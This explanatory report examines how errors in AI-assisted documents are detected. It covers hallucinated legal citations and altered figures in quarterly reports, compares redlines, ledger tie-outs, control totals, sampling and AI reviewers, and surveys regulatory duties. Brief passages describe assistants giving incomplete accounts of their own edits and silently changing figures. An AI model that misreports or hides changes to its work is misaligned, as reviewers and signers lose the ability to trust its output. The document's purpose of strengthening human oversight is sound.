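The recent figures may still rise, because a court can take months to rule on a filing and Charlotin may find the ruling later still. The evidence on whether newer models invent fewer citations is mixed. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, the latest they name, invented 6.57% of its citations, more than some earlier models did. It is no longer current,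 so the assistants people used in late 2026 may well do better.

Many of these errors provide little evidence about professional review, because people without a lawyer wrote the filings. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 British entries as involving people or companies that represented themselves, and 18 as involving lawyers. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which people who represented themselves accounted for 60% of cases in the United States.

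Individual cases are more informative, because judges often ask lawyers under oath how they prepared a document. Several lawyers had checked their documents in some way before filing them, but not against the real court decisions.

In a New York trademark case, a lawyer ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. The lawyer then filed two more documents with false citations, even after a warning from the court. The judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000.

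The best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, involved a similar mistake. When the court and the opposing side questioned several citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a 2026 Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original. Every edit by an assistant can introduce new errors, so an earlier review doesn't cover the new version. The controller could make the lawyer's mistake by spotting 48.1, asking the assistant to fix it, and sending the result without running a new redline.

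Small formatting jobs have also gone wrong. In a music copyright lawsuit, a lawyer for Anthropic had Claude write the citation for a real academic article, and Claude got the title and authors wrong, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). An analysis on Social Science Space found that court cases named the proofreading tool Grammarly, among other products, and concluded that even automated proofreading carries some risk.

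Courts have also issued orders with the same kind of error. In October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented passages of the law under dispute. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) explains that a law clerk had used an AI tool, and that the judge's court said the draft should never have gone on the record. The order was released even though the judge was responsible for it and had the legal training to check it.

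### Why altered figures rarely become public

Nearly all of these published mistakes are false citations or quotations, which are the easiest errors for an outsider to prove but not necessarily the most common ones that assistants make. Anyone can search a library catalogue for a book, and its supposed author can confirm that it does not exist. But if a company's controller publishes revenue of 48.1 million when the ledger shows 41.8 million, readers can't check the figure without access to the ledger.

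Outsiders can sometimes notice that two published figures conflict, but may not be able to tell which one is wrong. KPMG's withdrawn report stated that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as "their top investment priority", and cited only "KPMG research". GPTZero pointed out that a KPMG survey from the same month gave 71%. But the survey counted executives who considered AI *a* top priority, so the two figures may measure different things and both may be right. Only KPMG's own data could show whether either is wrong. Meanwhile, trade publications covered the report, and some repeated the 55% figure.

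A wrong figure, such as 48.1 in place of 41.8, also looks like a typing mistake, whereas an invented book attributed to a real professor makes people suspect a language model. If the company corrected its revenue figure, it might never learn that the assistant had changed it, and nobody would add the case to a list of AI errors.

The same bias probably affects the counts of different types of error in court. LawDistrict examined 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. A search of a legal database is enough to show that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read the decision to find a false quotation or a misleading description. Invented citations may therefore make up more than half of the errors counted partly because they are easier to catch.

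Even false citations often go unrecorded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026), a post on a legal blog, notes that courts miss many of them, or notice them but don't mention them. Most decisions by American state trial courts also lack a detailed written order, so a search of legal databases won't find what the judge noticed.

A count of published mistakes cannot give a detection rate. Suppose that AI assistants introduce 1,000 errors into one firm's reports and its reviewers catch 990, while a second firm's reports have only 20 errors and its reviewers catch ten. The detection rates are 99% and 50%, but each firm misses ten errors. If outsiders find and publish half of those, each firm has five published mistakes, and a reader who knows only about those five cannot tell which firm reviews its documents well.

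Trends are just as hard to interpret. The fall in court cases during 2026 could mean that assistants invent fewer citations, that lawyers check more of them before filing, or that judges and opponents notice fewer. The rise that *The Lancet*'s audit found could be due to wider use of AI, even if authors review as carefully as before.

Successful reviews mostly leave no public record. The journal editor removed Topaz's false citation before the paper was published, so it could not have been among the 4,046 in the audit. People know about it only because Topaz talked about it.

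*The Lancet*'s audit avoided part of the selection problem because it checked every eligible reference, whether or not anybody had complained. Only companies, their auditors or a regulator could do the equivalent for altered figures, by comparing a random sample of finished financial reports with the companies' own records. That would still count only the errors left in the finished reports. To calculate a detection rate, they would also need the version the assistant returned before anyone reviewed it, as the researchers had in the study of dictated medical notes. A company that saves the assistant's output alongside the final report already has both versions.

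## Review procedures for financial and other high-stakes documents

Keeping the version from before each edit also makes review easier, because software can compare the two files before anyone starts reading. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. The table lists six errors that the quarterly report could contain and shows whether each procedure would give the controller a visible sign of them.

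| Error in the finished report | Redline against the draft | Tie-out to the ledger | Recalculation | Control total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of 48.1 million instead of 41.8 | Yes | Yes | If the report also states growth | If the report breaks revenue down |
| Missing sentence about the licence sale | Yes | No | No | Only a count of the figures |
| Added claim about European demand | Yes | No | No | No |
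| "May need to renew" changed to "plans to renew" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Last quarter's figure left in place | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Figure already wrong in the team's draft | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Redlines

A redline shows all four kinds of alteration. The software finds the longest sequence of words that both versions contain in the same order and marks everything else as deleted or added. It marks a changed figure as reliably as a changed comma and runs in a few seconds.

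The redline should come from software that compares two saved files, because an assistant's list of its own changes can miss the accidental ones. Asking a second model to compare the versions isn't a safe substitute either. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models given both the original and the shortened document were still bad at identifying what was missing. A word processor's tracked changes are reliable only if tracking was on throughout. If somebody pastes the assistant's text into a clean file, that file won't show what changed.

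Suppose the software finds that 12 of the report's 300 figures have changed. Three are altered figures, seven are figures that the assistant rounded, and two have disappeared, including the 2.6 million from the licence sale. At the 44 seconds that InkSync's users spent on each verification, checking all 300 figures would take 3 hours and 40 minutes, while checking the changed ones would take

12 × 44 seconds ≈ 9 minutes.

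Those users were searching the web for facts about travel destinations, so both times are only illustrative. The ratio is more dependable, because if each check takes about the same time, 12 checks take one twenty-fifth as long as 300 at any speed. In Lijo's model, quicker checks also make checking worthwhile at lower error rates, so fewer errors go unnoticed.

The nine minutes cover only the figures. To catch the added claim about European demand or the change from "may need to renew" to "plans to renew", a reviewer must also read the rest of the redline. Forty pages of 500 words would take about 80 minutes at 250 words a minute, and probably longer with deletions and additions on every line. A reviewer who has just accepted 200 harmless wording changes may miss one that alters the meaning, for the same reasons that people miss rare targets in images.

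It therefore makes sense to compare the figures separately. A short program can list every number in each version and count how often it occurs. If 41.8 appears five times in the draft and four times in the edited report, while 48.1 goes from zero to one, the controller knows what to look for, even if the assistant has rewritten every sentence. The list looks the same if the assistant swaps revenue and costs. Comparing each number together with the words next to it would catch some of these swaps but cause more false alarms. The program should also look for numbers written as words.

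Moved text causes a similar problem in an ordinary redline. Many programs show a moved paragraph as one deleted block and one added block, so a changed figure inside it isn't marked separately. Charts and tables stored as images may not appear in the comparison.

A redline doesn't show errors that appear in both versions, such as last quarter's figures that the assistant failed to update. To find these outdated figures, a reviewer can compare the report with last quarter's published version and check any figures that match, since nearly all of them should have changed.

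The controller who finds 48.1 should correct it by hand, then compare the corrected file with the one just reviewed to confirm that nothing else changed. The comparison takes a minute or two and would have exposed the new false quotations in the Louisiana court filing described earlier.

### Tie-out when there is no earlier version

If the assistant instead wrote the report from the ledger and some notes, none of the 300 figures has an earlier version. A redline can't narrow the check to 12 figures, so the reviewer has to trace all 300. At 44 seconds each, the tie-out takes the full 3 hours and 40 minutes, far longer than for an edited report. A team that saves a day of writing may still save time overall.

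During a tie-out, the reviewer writes a reference to the source record beside each figure. The reviewer has to confirm the period, the unit and what the figure measures, as well as the amount. A ledger may show the same 41.8 million for a different quarter or subsidiary, or for revenue before returns.

Linking each figure in the draft to the ledger entry behind it can make this quicker. If each check then takes ten seconds, the whole tie-out takes 50 minutes. Some audit firms were already designing their tools to record the source data they use, according to the *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. But if the assistant chooses the links, it can choose the wrong ones. Software should confirm that the linked entry exists and contains the stated amount, and a person should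 confirm that it is the right entry.

Tie-out starts from what is on the page, so it misses anything the assistant left out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to work in the other direction, from the records to the report. Auditors likewise test for invented entries by starting from the accounts, and for missing ones by starting from the underlying documents. For the quarterly report, the reviewer could start with a list of everything it has to mention, such as one-off income, new debt and lawsuits, and mark any items missing from the text.

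The list has to come from a source other than the draft. Last quarter's report and the company's disclosure checklist are good starting points, but neither will include events that happened for the first time this quarter, so someone who knows about those events has to add them.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that nothing in a generated document points to what is missing, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. It concludes that reviewing the output can't satisfy a lawyer's duty, even in principle. The argument is convincing for a legal brief, where nobody has a complete list of the cases that matter. It is weaker for a quarterly report, because a company can list most of what the report needs. It doesn't apply to an edited document if the original survives, since a redline shows the missing text.

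### Recalculation and control totals

Many figures in a report depend on one another, and software can recalculate them in seconds. This would expose the conflict described earlier between revenue of 48.1 million and stated growth of 4%, but it wouldn't show which figure is wrong. Recalculation would find no conflict if the assistant had made the report consistent by changing the growth rate to 20%. It also can't check a figure that doesn't depend on others, such as the number of employees.

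A control total is useful when the reviewer can get the correct total independently. Suppose the ledger shows total revenue of 41.8 million, and the report divides it among four regions:

14.2 + 11.9 + 9.3 + 6.4 = 41.8

If the assistant changes 14.2 to 12.4, the regions add up to 40.0, which is 1.8 too low. Bookkeepers have long checked whether such a difference is a multiple of nine, because swapping two neighbouring digits always produces one, since (10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*). Here the difference is 18 tenths, or 9 × 2. The change from 41.8 to 48.1 is 63 tenths, or 9 × 7. Other errors sometimes give multiples of nine too, so this is only a hint about where to look.

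Errors that cancel each other out defeat a control total. If the assistant also changes 9.3 to 11.1, the regions add up to 41.8 again, with two of them wrong. Unrelated errors rarely cancel exactly, but a swap always does. An assistant that rebuilds the table and puts the first region's revenue in the second region's row leaves the total unchanged. The reviewer can catch this by multiplying each figure by its row number before adding. The correct table then gives

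(1 × 14.2) + (2 × 11.9) + (3 × 9.3) + (4 × 6.4) = 91.5,

while the table with the first two figures swapped gives 93.8. If both versions of the table exist, however, it is simpler to have software compare them row by row, and no errors can cancel.

The easiest control is to count the entries. If the ledger has 1,204 entries and the reorganised copy has 1,203, at least one is missing. But a matching count doesn't show that the entries are correct.

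The total must also be independent of the assistant, because if a controller asks the assistant to add up the regions and confirm the result, its total may be based on the same wrong figure. The tools can include some of these checks. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, suggests fixed rules that an AI component's output must satisfy, such as staying within a plausible range, citing sources and being numerically consistent. A revenue figure of 48.1 million would probably pass the range check and fail the consistency check.

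### Sampling

A reviewer who can't tie out 300 figures may check some of them, which is an effective way to find widespread errors. If the assistant got 30 of the 300 figures wrong, a random sample of 28 has a 95% chance of including at least one error and takes about 20 minutes to check at 44 seconds per figure.

It is a poor way to find rare ones. When only three figures are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* figures misses all three is

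[(300 − n)(299 − n)(298 − n)] / (300 × 299 × 298)

To bring this down to 5%, the reviewer has to check 189 figures, which takes more than two hours. A reviewer who finds one error would then have to check the rest.

A better plan for a drafted report is to check every figure where an error could do the most harm and sample the rest. Suppose the controller picks 40 figures, such as revenue, profit, cash and debt, and adds a random sample of 30 from the other 260. The 70 checks take about 51 minutes. If the three wrong figures are spread at random, there is only a 35% chance that at least one is among the 40. The plan protects the figures that investors rely on most, but an error in a less important figure, such as the number of office leases, may get through.

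*From Process to Evidence* argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each is a particular piece of writing, and a judgement about one doesn't carry over to the next. That is a good reason not to approve next quarter's report just because this one passed review. But the objection doesn't apply to sampling within a report, where the 300 figures form a fixed population.

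### A second reviewer

A second reviewer takes as much time as the first and usually finds fewer new errors. If two reviewers each catch half of the altered figures and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 75%. But if the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, they will catch 60%. Panko's three-person spreadsheet teams found fewer errors than three independent inspectors would have, so reviewers probably tend to miss the same errors.

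Two reviewers should be less likely to miss the same errors if they use different methods. One can read the redline while the other checks the main figures against their sources, without seeing the first reviewer's tick marks. The redline will show a dropped sentence, and the figure check can catch an error that was already in the team's own draft, which the redline wouldn't show. If both reviewers only read the finished report, they are likely to find the same clumsy sentences and miss the same believable but wrong number.

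A record of who checked which figures also makes it harder for each reviewer to assume that the other has done it.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

None of these procedures tells a company how many errors its reviewers miss. Planted errors can, and the calculation is simple. Suppose the company plants ten altered figures in a copy of the report, and the reviewer finds six of them along with three real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is

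3 / (6/10) = 5,

so about two remain. With only ten planted errors the estimate is very rough. A reviewer who finds six out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would put the number of real errors between three and 11. Results from several quarters would narrow the range.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, so some should be omissions. They should go into a separate copy that nobody can publish. After the review, staff transfer the real corrections to the clean version and run a redline to check that nothing else changed. The exercise takes reviewing time, and staff may resent it if managers use it to rank people. It is probably most useful for comparing procedures, for example by giving some reviewers a list of changed figures and others only the finished report.

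### Preventing alterations

Software can prevent an assistant from changing any figures. Before the edit, it replaces each figure with a label, such as REVENUE_Q3, and locks the values in a separate file. The assistant edits text that contains labels instead of figures, so it can't change 41.8 to 48.1. After the edit, the software puts the values back.

The assistant can still drop a label, put the label for costs in the sentence about revenue, change "rose" to "fell", or type a new number of its own. Simple programs can catch dropped labels by counting them and new numbers by searching the text for digits, but catching misplaced labels and changed words requires a redline. Labels also take time to set up, so they suit a quarterly report better than a one-off memo. Barry, in *AI Plays Telephone With Your Workplace Documents*, quotes Maxime Vermeir of the software company ABBYY, who recommends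 something similar for documents that feed into decisions. Vermeir says that mature systems extract the most important fields with fixed rules instead of a language model, and record where each field came from.

Linked figures also prevent stale numbers, as long as the link points to the current quarter. If somebody forgets to update the link, every figure in the report will be accurate but from the wrong quarter, so the reviewer should check the source file's date first.

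A less demanding safeguard is to have the assistant propose its edits one at a time. Each proposal is short enough to judge, and text outside it can't change. This also steers the assistant towards local edits, which did less damage than reorganising whole documents in the DELEGATE-52 tests. But InkSync's users saw every edit separately and still accepted most of the wrong ones. Reviewers faced with three hundred proposals would also be tempted to click "accept all".

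Software can make that click less dangerous by blocking any proposed change to a digit, date or unit until somebody opens the source and confirms it, while letting the controller accept the other changes in groups. The controller asked for tighter prose, so few proposals, if any, should need this confirmation.

How much review a company needs also depends on how thoroughly it has tested the assistant. The FRC says that less extensive review may be appropriate for a tool that performs consistently well in tests and whose users have been trained. Review may need to be more extensive when users write their own prompts, because central testing then gives less assurance. A controller who types a new request every quarter may therefore need more extensive review, as may a team whose supplier has just updated the model.

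### AI as a second reviewer

AI reviewers are cheap, never get bored, and are good at finding some kinds of error. In November 2026, Litvak published a test of how many errors they catch in ten psychology papers. Each paper had ten planted errors drawn from a list of 62 types, including wrong statistics and unsupported claims about causes. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text.

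| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Price per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

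These are seven of the 11 systems in the test. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial services for reviewing papers, and the rest are general-purpose models. The sample is small, so differences of a few errors mean little, and all of the models have newer versions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* also cites a separate study that planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system in that study found 71.6% of them.

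Combining different systems helped a great deal. Together they found 93 of the 100 errors, and the general-purpose models alone found 91. Running the same model three times added nothing, so a finance team that wants a second AI opinion should use a different model. The FRC's guidance suggests that a model can review its own work usefully if the prompt gives it different priorities, but Litvak's repeated runs didn't test that.

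The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing even one error would have been under 2%. They evidently miss the same kind of error, so adding more of them won't catch it.

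Better instructions may not help much either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the paper on AI checking of clinical notes, reports tests of five kinds of remedy: changing what the model checked, how it answered, how many votes it cast and how the prompt was worded, and letting a program rewrite the prompt. Each changed how readily the model reported an omission, but none made it good enough at telling a complete note from an incomplete one.

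Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much work these reviewers would create. The best system made about 51 comments per paper, and about seven of them matched planted errors. Some of the other 44 may have been right, since the original papers presumably had flaws of their own. Checking those 44 at 44 seconds each would take about half an hour per paper. A 40-page financial report could easily draw as many comments, and a controller who finds that the first 20 are trivial may not read the rest.

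The systems saw only the finished paper, so they could only judge whether it was plausible. An AI reviewer that sees only the finished document has no more reason than a person to doubt revenue of 48.1 million. It can do much better with access to the ledger. In Lijo's experiment, Claude corrected the error every time it looked up the line that revealed it. An AI reviewer is therefore probably most useful for finding the ledger entry behind each figure, while ordinary software compares the amounts. Audit firms told the PCAOB in 2024 that they saw potential in a similar use, comparing the amounts in financial statements with audited amounts.

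### Contracts, medical notes and court filings

Reviewers of other documents face the same choice between a redline and a tie-out. A redline usually suits a contract, because there is an earlier version to compare and lawyers already exchange redlines during negotiations. Figures matter less in a contract than small words such as "not", "may" and "except", so it also helps to run a program that counts these words in both versions. Changed definitions need particular care, because they can change the meaning of clauses that the redline shows as untouched.

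A medical note drafted from a recording has no earlier version to compare it with. The doctor can check each drug, dose and test result against the prescription record or the laboratory system in a few seconds per item, but this won't show that the note omits chest pain that the patient mentioned. The doctor can catch that omission only from the recording, or from memory soon after the visit.

Software can confirm that the cases cited in a court filing exist and that the quotations appear in them, as the Los Angeles court assistant did with its quotes. A lawyer still has to read each passage to see whether it supports the argument, and has to search independently of the draft to find missing cases that hurt the client. *From Process to Evidence* mentions a New York judge who called AI-generated filings that ignored controlling decisions a major problem.

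### What current rules require of the person who signs

Under section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits none needed to keep it from being misleading. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated them. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 for doing so wilfully. Crowe's *AI in Financial Reporting* concludes that the chief financial officer, who signs both certifications, is ultimately accountable for AI in a public company's reporting.

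The certification covers omissions as well as wrong figures, because an omission can mislead readers even when every remaining figure is correct. The edited report leaves out the sentence about the licence sale, which brought in 2.6 million of one-off income. Its readers would see a growing business, with revenue up 4% from 40.2 to 41.8 million, but without the sale, revenue fell to 39.2 million.

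Section 302 doesn't say how an officer should review a report. The officer's statements about its accuracy depend on what the officer knows, so honestly failing to notice the 48.1 million figure is different from knowing about it. The duty to maintain controls is harder to avoid, because a company that lets an assistant rewrite its report without a procedure for comparing the figures may have a weak control even in a quarter when nothing goes wrong.

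On December 3, 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, applied these principles to AI. His statement, listed by Targeted News Service as *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. According to 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese news report, Hohl said that management can't pass responsibility for the accounts to a technology supplier, and called over-reliance on AI tools a failure of human accountability. He said companies should increase human review while a system's reliability is unproven. They may later stop checking every output as it appears, but must keep humans overseeing the system. Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) adds that, according to the SEC, companies mainly use AI for accounting research and document review, and some have begun using it when closing and consolidating their accounts.

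Hohl's speech of December 2025, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, includes a note that staff statements have no legal force and create no new obligations. The SEC chose this approach deliberately. Ho (2026), in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, reports that a deputy chief accountant, Michal Dusza, said in June that the tools were too varied and changing too fast for prescriptive guidance. Dusza also asked whether managers know where their staff are using AI, which matters for review because a controller who doesn't know that an assistant has edited a page has no reason to ask for a redline.

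Auditors work under similar expectations. Firms told the PCAOB in 2024 that a person who uses an AI tool remains responsible for the work, and that supervisors should review it as diligently as any other work. The document reporting these views set no rules. Equal diligence may not be enough. A supervisor who knows that a careful colleague has only tightened the prose can reasonably skip the figures, but an AI assistant may have changed them. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says that existing standards still largely govern AI tools in auditing, and that the PCAOB requested public comment in 2026.

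The UK's FRC published guidance on AI in auditing in March 2026. It lists invented content, omissions and distortions as ways a model's output can fail, and leaves the extent of human review to professional judgement. The guidance addresses audit firms, so it doesn't directly bind a company's controller. The binding duties come from existing standards, under which the FRC says the firm and the partner in charge of an audit keep full responsibility for its quality. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* describes a similar statement from the UK and Irish accountancy bodies that AI tools don't reduce the personal responsibility of accountants in general.

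The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board is due to publish a guide during 2027 on how audit teams should use and oversee AI tools, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). It is one of four guides, which add no new requirements. The board published the first in November 2026.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest provisions on human oversight probably don't cover the controller's assistant. Article 14, which names automation bias, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027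 at the latest for uses like these, so a company should confirm which date is in force.

The Act's preamble lists improving the language of an existing document as an example of a lower-risk task. The controller asked for almost exactly that. The benchmarks described earlier suggest that an AI assistant given such a request can still change the document's content, although the consequences depend on the document.

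Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act's timetable, the requirement applies from August 2, 2026. The article doesn't specify what the reviewer must do. A quick plausibility reading might qualify, so the exemption gives little assurance that the figures are right.

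### Whether a named reviewer is enough

Regulators have good reasons for insisting on a responsible human. An assistant can't lose its licence or pay a fine, and its supplier doesn't know the company's business. If no specific person is responsible, everyone can assume that someone else has checked. A general duty also survives changes in technology better than a rule about a particular tool. Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) quotes Mark Babington of the FRC as saying that the firms and responsible individuals are the ones "who are accountable for audit quality".

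Responsibility can also improve the checking. A chief financial officer who faces prison for a knowingly false certification has a reason to pay for tie-outs and the power to delay a report until they are finished. A junior employee who doubts the figures may lack both the incentive and the power.

Critics reply that a signature doesn't give anyone the means to find an error. Jackie Swanson, a managing partner at the research firm Gartner, told Barry that most companies have "no verification framework worth the name", and that almost none check AI output systematically on a large scale. *From Process to Evidence* argues that reading a document can't reveal what is missing from it. The evidence from earlier sections supports the critics on this. Doctors signed notes that still had blanks in them, and a judge signed an order that cited a nonexistent decision, even though they were all responsible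 for what they signed.

The regulators' texts call for more than a signature. The FRC treats human review as one of four safeguards, along with system design, testing and staff training. In Hohl's statement, the amount of review depends on how well a company has established that its system is reliable. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* recommends direct human review for high-risk uses of AI and a check of exceptions for lower-risk ones. But none of these texts requires the reviewer to compare the document with the earlier version or the source records, so a company could nominally follow them by having someone read only the finished report.

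How much protection that reviewer offers depends on what the company provides. Suppose the controller receives the finished report an hour before the deadline, with no earlier draft and no list of changes. At 44 seconds per figure, the controller can check 81 of the 300 figures. The controller's signature also covers the other 219, so if 48.1 million is among them, the signature only determines who is blamed. With the old draft and a list of the 12 changed figures, the controller could check all 12 against the ledger in the same hour and still read part of the redline.
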